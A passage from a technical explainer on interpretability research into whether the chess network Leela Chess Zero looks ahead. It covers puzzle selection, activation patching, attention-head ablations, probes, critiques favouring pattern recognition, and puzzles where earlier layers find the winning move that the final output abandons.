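| Small network, 1st move | At most 10% | 2% | 35% |
| Small network, 3rd move | At most 10% | 6% | 80% |
| Leela, 1st move | At least 50% | 85% | 90% |
| Leela, 3rd move | At least 50% | 97% | 95% |
| Small network, 2nd move | At least 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Result | | Kept | Dropped |

The fork doesn't qualify as a position that requires calculation, because the small network finds it. A knight attacking both a king and a rook is a simple geometric pattern, and Leela's 90% could come from recognizing that pattern. In the queen sacrifice, capturing with the rook is Black's only legal move, so any network that spreads its probability only over legal moves will give it 100%.

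The second row of the table may be surprising, since it requires the small network to give a low probability to a checkmate in one move. If the network had given the mate 40%, the cutoff would have excluded the puzzle, although the queen sacrifice would have been just as hard to find. Cruz describes the cutoff as applying only to the first move, in which case the puzzle would stay even with the mate at 40%.

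### Making a corrupted position

Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each puzzle position. It should be almost identical to the original, because if too many activations differ, patching them reveals little about look-ahead. But the difference has to change which move is best.

Jenner and colleagues generated candidates by making one change at a time. They added a pawn of either colour on an empty square, removed a pawn, or moved any other piece to an empty square. After they discarded illegal positions, this usually left a few hundred candidates per puzzle. They then applied three filters, one of which uses log odds:

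log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a fall from 2% to 1% counts about as much as a fall from 67% to 50%, so changes in very small probabilities remain visible.

- Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. Since it started at 50% or more, its log odds fall by at least 2.2.
- The small network's log odds for the same move may fall by at most 0.2. If it gave the queen sacrifice 2% before, it must still give it about 1.6%.
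- The position must not become much better for the solver. Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing may rise by at most 0.1.

From the remaining candidates, the researchers choose the one that least changes the small network's probabilities across all moves. They measure the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They call the numerical cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary".

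Suppose that in the invented queen sacrifice, White also has a rook on a1, and Black also has a queen and a bishop on d7. Four candidates might fare as follows.

| Change | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| White's rook moves from a1 to b1 | Rejected, because the sacrifice still works and Leela still plays it |
| White's knight moves from h6 to a3 | Rejected, because Black can now take the queen for nothing and the small network probably responds to that |
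| Black's queen moves to a square where a pawn can take it | Rejected, because White's position becomes much better |
| Black's bishop moves from d7 to e8 | Possibly kept, because the bishop can now take the knight on f7 |

The researchers want changes like the bishop move, which leaves the first two moves as they were and spoils only the third. Such a change should affect a network that looks ahead but not one that relies on a simple rule about queens and exposed kings.

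This procedure relies on Leela's own output, without a chess engine to check that the tactic fails in the corrupted position. It also keeps only corrupted positions in which Leela changes its move. If Leela still sacrificed the queen with the bishop on e8, that would suggest it had recognised the pattern without taking f7 into account, but the first filter would discard the position. Leela's change of move in the corrupted positions is therefore no evidence of calculation, because the researchers selected for it. Patching can still show which activations the change depends on.

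### What the filter favours

In 83% of the kept puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, compared with 47% of the original 900,000. By these figures, about 4.4% of puzzles with a shared target square passed the filter, but only 0.8% of the others did. Jenner and colleagues explain that the solver often sacrifices a piece, which the opponent then takes, and that sacrifices may be especially hard for the small network.

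A shared square can come from an even exchange instead of a sacrifice, since an exchange also begins with two moves to the same square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* counts a puzzle as a sacrifice if the solver's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, 26% of those Leela solved were sacrifices by this definition. Applying the same test to the 22,500 puzzles would show how many of the shared squares come from exchanges.

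In most of the puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so any average over the whole set mostly reflects these cases. As with the knight sacrifice on g6, an effect on the shared square could be due to either move. The two moves land on different squares in the other 17%, or about 3,800 puzzles. These are enough to analyse separately, and Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in them.

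Because the set includes only puzzles that Leela solves, it also can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead and still gets the move wrong, or how much of its overall strength depends on look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found 8,648 other puzzles that meet similar criteria but that Leela fails, even though one of its earlier layers ranked the right move first.

The puzzle filter uses only the networks' move probabilities, not their activations. So if patching f7 has a much larger effect than patching other squares, the choice of puzzles alone did not guarantee that result.

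### Hard for a network, easy for a club player

The invented queen sacrifice is a smothered mate, one of the best-known patterns in chess, and many club players would play it at once because they have seen it before. Such a puzzle can be hard for the small network without requiring calculation. If the network's 390,000 parameters leave no room to store the pattern, the puzzle passes the filter, but Leela may have stored it.

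The small network, Little Demon 2, may also fail for reasons that have little to do with calculation. It is convolutional, so it could miss a simple tactic because the pieces involved are far apart, a distance that is not a problem for Leela's attention heads.

Lichess's human difficulty ratings, which are based on the results of the many people who have tried each puzzle, are an obvious alternative. Jenner and colleagues preferred the small network because it measures difficulty for networks more directly and avoids human peculiarities. Their method also works in fields without human ratings.

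Even so, human ratings are some guide to what is hard for Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* read off the move that each of Leela's layers would choose and found that, at every layer, the share of puzzles solved fell as the human rating rose. Ratings would probably also flag the smothered mate as easy, since many players know it by heart. But a puzzle can have a high rating because people overlook a move that a small network may find easily, such as a long bishop retreat.

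A researcher could require both a high human rating and a low probability from the small network. This would remove more familiar patterns than either filter alone, but it would also leave fewer puzzles. It would not remove patterns that Leela has learned but people have not. Leela's training included far more positions than any player sees in a lifetime, so there could be many such patterns.

### Sorting puzzles by their target squares

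Since puzzles with and without a shared square gave different results, Cruz divided them further with a notation. Each move gets a digit for its target square. The first square is 1, and a move to a new square gets the next unused digit. The smothered mate has the target squares g8, g8 and f7, so it is a 112 puzzle. The knight fork, with c7, d8 and a8, is a 123 puzzle.

| Pattern | What happens |
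|---|---|
| 111 | All three moves land on one square, as in a series of captures |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver continues elsewhere |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the solver captures there |
| 123 | Each move has its own target square |

An M before the digits marks a line that contains checkmate, and an N marks one that does not, so the smothered mate belongs to M112. Cruz leaves out the squares the pieces start from, after finding that they made little difference. The notation also separates puzzles by length. A five-move line such as 11234 does not count as 112, whereas Jenner and colleagues' set mixes lines of three, five and more moves.

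This division lets a researcher check whether a result holds only for sacrifices or also for other tactics. But the number of patterns grows quickly with the length of the line, so the groups become small. Cruz analysed only groups with more than 50 puzzles.

Cruz also had to relax the filter to collect about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. He let the small network give the 1st move a probability of up to 20% and dropped the condition on the opponent's reply. He also required the 7th move's target square to differ from those of the solver's earlier moves, because patching could not isolate it otherwise. A weaker effect for the 7th move than for the 3rd may therefore reflect the greater distance, the easier 1st moves or the less predictable replies. Applying the looser filter to three-move puzzles would help separate these explanations.

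### Puzzles with two good lines

Neither set can show whether Leela compares different lines, because each puzzle has one clear solution. Cruz therefore looked for positions where Leela assigns at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After either move, Leela had to assign at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the two lines had to be correct. Cruz excluded checkmates because Leela seemed to process them differently.

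The two 1st moves and the two 3rd moves all had to have different target squares, so that an effect on one of these squares could correspond to only one of the moves. The corrupted positions had to meet the earlier criteria for both lines, because a change that spoiled only one line would make the effects hard to compare.

Roughly one in 6,700 Lichess puzzles (609 of 4,062,423) met all these conditions. Cruz adds that Leela's probabilities for the two moves still differed noticeably in half to two thirds of the 609. Each condition removes a possible confounder, but together they leave positions so unusual that the results may not apply to ordinary play.

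### Near-identical positions in which the tactic fails

Two versions of the queen sacrifice position, one with Black's bishop on d7 and the other with it on e8, would make a good test pair, as long as the researcher chooses them without consulting Leela. An engine such as Stockfish can confirm that the sacrifice wins in the first position and loses in the second. The researcher then counts how often Leela plays the sacrifice in each. A network that responds mainly to the general pattern should often play the losing sacrifice in the second position, and the filter for corrupted positions discards these failures.

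A network could also succeed on such pairs by using a more detailed pattern, one that includes the condition that no black piece guards f7. Varying the reason the tactic fails would help. Removing the pawn on h7 leaves f7 unguarded but gives the king a way out. Other changes could put a different defender within reach of f7, or let Black capture the queen with a piece that also protects f7. A network that calculates can handle all of these with one procedure, whereas a stored pattern needs a separate condition for each. Training is less likely to have supplied that condition when the defence is unusual.

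Varying the reason would also help answer the objection to the effect on h4 in the knight sacrifice, namely that the square may hold only a fact about the current board. Removing the pawn on h7, unlike moving the bishop to e8, does not change which pieces guard f7. If patching f7 from the position without the pawn still had a large effect, the objection would be much less convincing.

Another check is to mirror the puzzles, swapping the left and right sides of the board. If neither side can still castle, the mirrored solution works just as well, but the position may be much less familiar. Kings castle more often on the right, as White sees the board, so smothered mates in the left-hand corner are probably rarer in training. A large drop in Leela's success on mirrored puzzles would suggest that it relies on stored patterns. This would not be conclusive, because a chess network might have learned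 to look ahead better on one side of the board, just as the Go network Leela Zero seemed to need separate channels for ladders in different directions.

Finally, the puzzles that the small network solves can serve as a comparison group. If patching the 3rd move's target square had as large an effect in simple forks as in the hard puzzles, the effect would not be specific to positions that require calculation. The two groups would need similar proportions of 112 and 123 puzzles and similar confidence from Leela, since a difference in either could by itself change the size of the effect.

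## Testing Leela Chess Zero for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 suitable puzzles, each paired with a corrupted position, to test the hypothesis that Leela stores information about the 3rd move on the squares involved in that move, and that its choice of the 1st move depends on this information. Leela received only the starting position and had no external search, so any look-ahead had to happen during a single pass through its 15 layers.

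### Patching one square at a time

Their first test used activation patching. For the knight sacrifice on g6, it works like this:

1. Run Leela on the original position and note the probability of the sacrifice.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and save all the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but after one chosen layer, replace the 768 activations of one square with the saved ones.
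4. Let the remaining layers finish, and note the new probability of the sacrifice.
5. Do the same for every other square and layer, which makes 64 × 15 = 960 patches per puzzle.

The effect of a patch is the fall in the correct move's log odds:

effect = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′))

Here p is the probability before the patch and p′ the probability after it. A patch has an effect only if the square's activations differ between the two positions and the later layers use the difference. Patching can't reveal information that is the same in both positions, however much Leela relies on it.

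### The 3rd move's target square

Averaged over all the puzzles, the effects followed the same order as in the knight sacrifice. The corrupted square mattered most in the early layers, the 3rd move's target square stood out in the middle layers, and the 1st move's target square dominated in the late layers. Patching the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 lowered the correct move's log odds by an average of 1.88.

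A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, so a fall of 1.88 leaves

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. If Leela starts at 90%, the same fall leaves it at 58%, so an average-sized effect would not always change the chosen move.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the corrupted one and the two target squares. These maximum effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most important of the 61 squares in each puzzle. Those squares include the ones occupied by the kings and most other pieces, so the result can't just mean that Leela depends on the busy parts of the board.

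The squares of the 2nd move did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the 1st move look worse. A simpler explanation may be the choice of corrupted positions. In the invented smothered mate from the previous section, Black has to take the queen whether the bishop is on d7 or e8. Leela could represent that capture and depend on it heavily, but patching would replace the information with an almost identical copy.

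Jenner and colleagues also don't know why the square a piece leaves matters so much less than the one it lands on. Their hypothesis allowed for either square, so the results support a narrower version in which Leela stores future moves mainly on their target squares.

### A link from the 3rd move back to the 1st

Information on h4 can influence the knight move only if something carries it to g6 or to the knight's own square. To find what carries it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

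They noticed that this head often has a large attention weight that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In 29.8% of puzzles, it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. When they set only this weight to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

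Out of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights Leela computes for a position, this one connects exactly the two squares specified in the hypothesis. Its position in the network also fits, since the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square matters most after layer 12. But in most puzzles the loss was below 1.5, so probably either Leela has other ways to carry the information or the information is not always necessary.

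### Heads that follow the pieces

To judge the rook's move to h4, a network also has to work out what a rook on h4 would do. Leela has attention heads whose weights resemble the moves of one type of piece. A "knight head", for example, mostly links squares a knight's move apart. By looking at attention patterns in random positions, Jenner and colleagues found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360 heads. They found few queen heads and suspect that Leela handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

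If Leela uses these heads to work out the consequences of the 3rd move, blocking them at that move's target square should hurt its performance. For a rook move to h4, the researchers would zero every weight that carries information out of h4 in the rook heads, except the weights to the square the rook came from. Leela could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook attacks from h4. They used only puzzles whose solution continues after the 3rd move, so that there were consequences left to work out.

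In 60% of these puzzles, the correct move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. The drop depended on both the square and the type of piece, since blocking a random square or the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

This intervention is bigger than the one on L12H12, since it involves 1,827 weights (63 in each of 29 rook heads). A random square is also a rather weak control, because most squares have nothing to do with the tactic. A stricter control would be a square that the same rook could reach but has no reason to go to. If blocking that square did as much damage, the rook heads might only represent which lines are open on the present board.

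### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The third test was a probe that tries to name the 3rd move's target square. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its weights, by comparing the activations of two squares:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and y is the square being scored. h_y and h_t₁ are the 768 activations on y and on t₁. The matrices U and V each reduce one of these sets of activations to 32 numbers, and the probe multiplies the two sets of 32 together to get a score for y. The constant c and both matrices are learned in training. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe is bilinear because the score is linear in the activations of each square separately. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes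 from.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it predicted the correct target square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela reached 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from picking a square at random, presumably because the input alone rules out many squares.

The comparison shows that training put the information into the activations, but it can't show that Leela represents the square as part of a future move. In the smothered mate, the knight on h6 can already jump to f7 and give check, although Black's rook would take it. A network that encoded this possible check would hold information on f7 that could help the probe, without representing the position after the queen sacrifice. In the knight fork, by contrast, the knight on b5 can't reach a8 until it has moved to c7. Testing the probe only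 on puzzles where the 3rd move is not yet legal would therefore be more informative.

### When the opponent moves to another square

In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves have different target squares, the effects were much weaker but mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, where setting the other 4,095 weights to zero did more damage than removing the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this head may have a different function in these puzzles.

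Cruz sorted the puzzles into finer categories and found the same limit. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 in puzzles with the pattern 112, such as the smothered mate. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. Among 112 puzzles, the link from the 3rd move to the 1st mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. The best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to serve mainly one kind of tactic, and researchers know much less about how Leela handles the others.

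The puzzles with different target squares also help show which move causes an effect on a square shared by the 1st and 2nd moves, such as g6. In these puzzles, patching the 1st move's target still has a large effect in the late layers, but patching the 2nd move's target does not. Cutting the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's has even less effect than cutting the link from the 3rd's to the 1st's. The effects on shared squares therefore probably come from the 1st move.

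*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated all three tests on its set of puzzles that Leela fails and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

### The 5th and 7th moves

If Leela follows a line of play, the solver's later moves should leave traces too. Cruz looked for traces of the 5th and 7th moves, the solver's third and fourth. The effect of patching the 5th move's target square depended heavily on how the 3rd, 4th and 5th moves related to one another.

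| Pattern | 3rd, 4th and 5th moves | Effect of patching the 5th move's target square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver continues elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the solver captures there | Hardly any |

Patching the 3rd move's target square produced the same order of effects, with the largest in type 112 puzzles, followed by type 123 and then type 122. In type 122, the 3rd move captures on the square where the opponent has just landed. Such a capture is often obvious, which may be why Leela stores less about it in advance.

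L12H12 also reappeared in 11223 puzzles, where it carries information from the 5th move's target square to the 1st's, as well as to the 3rd's. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a certain relation between moves, whether it occurs at the start of a line or later. This is some of the better evidence for a general mechanism, because a network that had stored each tactic separately would have no obvious need to reuse the head. But in some cases, such as 12334 puzzles, the head did not link the squares Cruz expected. Cruz also worked out the rule from these same results, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

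The evidence for the 7th move is weak. In puzzles where the solver's moves all have different targets, patching the 7th move's target had a small effect, and a probe for that target did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Cruz describes the 7th move as probably the limit of Leela's look-ahead, but the looser filter for these puzzles may also have weakened the effect.

In 12345 puzzles, probes predicted both sides' target squares with high accuracy, usually best at layer 13. Patching the opponent's squares had no strong effect, as one would expect if Leela represents the opponent's reply but that reply is the same in the original and corrupted positions. The probe results are more convincing for the 4th move than for the 2nd, because probes on the untrained network also predicted the 2nd fairly well.

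### The knight sacrifice in a newer network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. The paper breaks the network's computations into simpler features, removes each feature's contribution one at a time, and records which other features and moves this affects. One of its examples is the knight sacrifice on g6.

BT4 showed a similar arrangement to the older network. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in the last layer carried this information back to g6. Other features on g6 represented that Black's pawn on h7 guards the square. This comes closer than the earlier experiments to showing how the network takes Black's reply into account, although the pawn already guards g6 in the current position, so detecting this doesn't require look-ahead.

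In a defensive example, the opponent's queen and rook threatened mate on h7, and BT4 chose a knight move that prevented it. A feature on h7 represented that the knight could defend that square, and a later feature carried this information to the square where the knight would land. So the network seems to send information back from a future square in defence as well as in attack. Both examples are single positions, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens in other positions.

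### Calculation or patterns that span several moves

The main objection to calling any of this look-ahead came from a reader of Jenner's online post about the paper. The reader suggested that Leela recognises multi-move patterns. Early in training, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it would add exceptions for positions where the sacrifice fails because a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or because a black knight on g2 guards h4. Like the feature account of this sacrifice, the suggestion can explain an effect on h4 without look-ahead. The reader concluded that the paper's methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle.

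A network that calculates and one that stores patterns differ in how well they handle new positions. If no training position had shown a bishop blocking a particular mate, a network that calculates could still find the defence by combining how bishops move with how a block stops a check, but a network that stores patterns would miss it.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn the bishop's defence only for a rook on h4, for any rook on the h-file, for rook mates anywhere, or for bishop mates as well. The further a network generalises, the closer it comes to a general algorithm. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, citing its attention heads, which seem to perform the same function across a wide range of positions.

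The heads are evidence against the simplest version of the pattern account, in which Leela memorises each tactic separately. They are compatible with a version in which many stored patterns share the same heads for computing where pieces can go and passing on the result. The interventions show which information Leela uses and how it travels, but not how many separate rules produced that information.

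The reader proposed an experiment to distinguish between the accounts. It would train a network to choose moves and predict forced checkmates, but leave one tactic out of the positions used for mate prediction. The network would still learn to play the tactic, and if it calculates, it should also predict the mate at the end. The reader expected the network to miss the mate. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrowly defined tactic and was unsure about a broad one. He also noted that success was more likely if the two outputs shared most of their computation, so the experiment might not settle the question.

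### Composed chess problems

The same reader later ran a test that needed no new training. Leela both chooses a move and estimates the probability of winning, so if it finds the first move of a forced mate by calculating the mate, its estimate should also be high. The test used composed problems, which people design to be hard to guess and which look unlike ordinary games. From 193,704 problems on a German association's website, the reader kept 1,895 that Stockfish confirmed as sound and that had only one winning move.

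Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mating positions. But its estimated probability of winning averaged only about 40% when it found a mating move, against about 30% when it missed one. For solved mates, the estimate varied little with the mate's length. When the winning side was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even though Leela had picked the winning move. Leela also found longer mates easier than shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a player who calculates.

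The reader concluded that deliberate calculation can't explain much of Leela's success at puzzles, but accepted that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit the results. One of the paper's researchers replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela, which may have found many first moves because they looked natural. Jenner and colleagues had used the small network to remove such cases. The researcher agreed that look-ahead may explain only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not agree that the test had ruled out a larger part.

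The low confidence is the stronger part of the reader's evidence, because it shows that on unusual positions Leela often picks a winning move without rating the position as won. The result for longer mates is weaker. The reader's explanation is that short problems tend to have more surprising first moves, and if so, length is a poor measure of how much calculation a problem needs. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy fell from 97.0% for mates in two to 70.7% for mates in five. That pattern is more consistent with calculation, but longer puzzles would have lower scores anyway if a puzzle counted as solved only when every move was right.

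The disagreement is partly about which positions to use, so it would help to run the confidence test on the 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues report that their look-ahead results also hold for Leela's value output, so that output should be a fair measure on these puzzles. One could compare Leela's estimated win probability for each puzzle with its estimate for a near-identical position where Stockfish confirms that the tactic fails. If Leela follows the line to its end, the first estimate should be much higher.

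*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position that suggests BT4 is unreliable at even very short calculations. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Removing the pawn would not have changed the choice of a player who had calculated the mate.

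### One line or several

None of this shows that Leela searches, in the sense of comparing lines of play. Jenner gives an example of look-ahead without search, in which a network might examine one promising line and, if it ends badly, switch to a safe-looking move without examining where that leads. He suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but says that his evidence is anecdotal.

Cruz tested the idea on the 609 puzzles in which Leela does not clearly favor either of two first moves, which begin lines A and B. Patching the target square of B's 3rd move often made A's 1st move more likely, and the same was true with A and B swapped. Information about both continuations was therefore active in the same pass through the network. The groups Cruz reports in detail are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

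Leela could produce this result by looking ahead along each line separately, comparing the two moves' scores only at the last step, and playing the move with the higher score. Its move probabilities add up to 1, so lowering only B's score makes A more likely. Suppose Leela gives each move 45%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1 on the scale that the softmax uses, A rises to about 63%, even though A's own score hasn't changed.

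L12H12 behaved this way in these puzzles, linking the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, without significant links between the lines. Cruz did find links between lines in a few positions he constructed, where two different first moves led to mate. But no Lichess puzzle had this property, and Leela sometimes missed both mates, so these positions may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports similar results for BT4. For each of BT4's two most likely moves, the researchers listed the 100 features with the most influence on the move's probability. The two lists overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63%. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The paper calls this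 parallel reasoning. However, because of how Leela scores moves, two moves on different squares would probably rely on different features even if the network did not look ahead.

Look-ahead along one line is well supported for the 3rd move in tactical puzzles that Leela solves, if the term includes learned patterns that refer to future moves. The evidence that Leela can follow two lines at once, with their scores competing, is weaker. Whether it compares the opponent's possible replies is untested. Chess players would consider that comparison essential to calculation, since a line is only as good as its result against the best defence. Cruz's puzzles can't show whether Leela does this because it had to be confident of a single reply in each line.

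A suitable position would have a tempting first move and several plausible replies, only one of which refutes it. The researcher would replace the activations at that reply's target square with activations from a position where the reply is impossible. If Leela assigns the tempting move a low probability because of that reply, the patch should raise the probability.

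## When the network computes the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solves. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the original version of the same network by reading a choice of move from every layer. Later revisions, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, focus on puzzles where the move read from an earlier layer wins but the network's final move doesn't.

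### Reading a move from every layer

They used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. A network normally applies its output step only to the activations from its last layer. The logit lens applies it to activations from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. For Leela, this gives a probability for every legal move after each of the 15 layers, and also before the first. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

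The method relies on each layer adding to the existing activations, which keeps them in a roughly similar format throughout the network. Leela complicates this because it normalises the activations twice in every layer, which means rescaling them to a standard average and spread:

new activations = normalise(2.34 × old activations + what the layer adds)

In many language models, the running total stays unnormalised until the end, so the lens can take it from any layer. In Leela, activations from layer 6 normally go through 16 more normalisations before reaching the output step. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep these normalisations but zero out everything the later layers would add. They also drop the constants the later normalisations add. Keeping the constants instead changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

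Some versions of the lens train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. That would have been a poor choice here, because the researchers wanted to study disagreements with the final output, and this training penalises them.

Leela never uses these intermediate choices. Saying that layer 6 "picks" a knight move means only that the output step would choose that move if the remaining layers added nothing.

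### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues measured how good each layer's moves are by holding a tournament between the layers. Each pair of layers played 400 games from 200 openings, always choosing the most probable move.

| Move read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
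| Output | 2,268 |

Strength hardly changes through the middle of the network, and the last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. The sharp rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 passes information about the 3rd move back to the 1st. That fits the look-ahead account, but late activations are also closer to the format that the output step takes as input, so the lens may give too low an estimate of the middle layers' strength.

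Strength rises steadily through the layers, but the preferred move often changes. Up to about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the solution was a knight sacrifice that led at layer 6 with 26.7%. By layer 9 a queen check that loses the queen had overtaken it, and at layer 12 a rook move was ahead, but the sacrifice finished at 87.5%.

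### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the winning first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles forgotten. Using filters like those of the look-ahead study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability once it reached those positions, so it could have finished the line after the right first move.

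Forgotten puzzles are less common in a general set of puzzles. Leela failed about 1,140 of 10,000, and the study's figures imply that roughly 450 of these were forgotten.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table follows three of Black's moves through the network.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
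| Queen takes on f1, which wins | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2, which loses | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8, which loses | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The correct choice at layer 0 is weak evidence that the network computed the right move, because four queen captures share 98% of the probability there and three of them lose badly. The layer seems to favour queen captures in general. By layer 12 the network has separated the winning capture from the losing ones, which is much better evidence. The last two layers then shift most of the probability to retreats.

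This puzzle is fairly typical. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

### The value output

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output favors the position after the winning move. This comparison requires playing the moves on the board and running the network again on the resulting positions, so it does not show that the network had computed the right move when it chose another.

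Before the winning move, the value output underestimates the position in forgotten puzzles. It gives the player to move a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the winning move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the queen example, Leela estimates a 96.0% chance of losing before the capture and a 99.8% chance of winning after it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the moves the policy would play. When they weight the value after each legal move by that move's probability, they get an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%, so the two outputs are consistent. But the value output learned from games played with search, and search finds the winning move in nearly all these puzzles. An accurate estimate would be much higher than 21.6%, so both outputs miss the win.

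### Was the quiet move what training asked for?

Leela's policy was trained to imitate search, so if the search also chose the quiet moves, Leela would be playing as it was trained to. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. The search ranked the winning move first in 99.4% of them and gave it 93.1% of the visits on average. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the training target would have been the winning move.

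The researchers also ran the full engine with its usual settings, taking the policy from either the output or layer 13. The value estimates came from the complete network in both cases. When the search covers only one position, the engine plays the policy's first choice.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, policy from output | Forgotten, policy from layer 13 | Solved, policy from output | Solved, policy from layer 13 |
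|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The first row partly follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles, since the output gets every forgotten puzzle wrong by definition. It also shows that in more than half of them, the right move had already stopped being the top choice before the last layer. On solved puzzles, the last layer clearly helps when there is no search. With enough search, the engine finds the winning move whichever policy it starts from.

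### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, patching the 3rd move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones, though probes on an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles.

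These results show that Leela represents the 3rd move, but an earlier layer could have picked the 1st move for some other reason. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles that showed the patching effect and in which the winning move still led at layer 13. They cut the one link in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. Also cutting the matching link in L13H3, another head Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4%.

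Both percentages are minimums, because the information may reach the first move's square by other routes. Look-ahead therefore supports the right choice in a good share of these puzzles, though in others the right choice may have been luck. A puzzle counts as forgotten if the winning move is the top choice at any earlier layer, so the network has many chances to pick it. The winning move is also a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of cases, and a layer that generally favours such moves will sometimes be right without calculating.

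Testing the middle layers on near-identical positions in which the tactic fails would show how much was luck.

### Measuring what each layer favours

Since the lost moves are mostly sacrifices and the replacements mostly quiet, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. They measured this with the Stockfish 8 concepts that McGrath and colleagues had probed for. For each legal move, they calculated how much it would change a concept's score, then averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

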